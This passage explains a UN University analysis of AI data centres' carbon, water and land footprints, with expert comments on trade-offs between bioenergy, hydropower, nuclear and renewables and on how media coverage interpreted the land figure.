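Aczel and colleagues count water and land use as well as carbon because low-carbon electricity can require a lot of water and land. Replacing coal with bioenergy, such as power from burning crops or wood, reduces the carbon footprint by 72% on average but makes the water footprint more than 30 times as large and the land footprint 100 times as large. Brazil relies heavily on hydropower, and its electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average but water and land footprints almost three times the average. Judging AI by carbon alone could mean "solving one problem while creating other problems", Aczel said in CIBSE Journal's *UN reveals environmental costs of AI infrastructure*. Madani told Axios that the analysis is meant to encourage dealing with AI's side effects early, not to argue against AI.

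Verónica Bolón-Canedo, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, called the work solid and welcomed its attention to water. The argument that carbon, water and land footprints can conflict is strongest for bioenergy and hydropower. Pinheiro Privette expects solar and wind power to reduce data centres' indirect water use, because they need much less water than coal or nuclear plants. The three footprints do not always conflict. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that France's electricity, most of it nuclear, has smaller carbon, water and land footprints per kilowatt-hour than that of the United Kingdom, Germany or Italy.

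The land figure is the hardest to interpret. The 14,500 square kilometres covers the power supply of all data centres, including reservoirs and fuel extraction, though Milton describes it as land for AI data centres. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AI boom could strain global water and power supplies by 2030* explains most of this correctly but adds the mineral supply chains for AI hardware, which the UN University authors did not quantify. The effect on the land also depends on the power source, since a reservoir floods the land beneath it, while a farmer can usually keep growing crops between wind turbines.

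Aczel and colleagues recommend that companies report their footprints using both local intensities and the world average, so that readers can see which places bear the burden. Their own totals for 2030 use only the world average.
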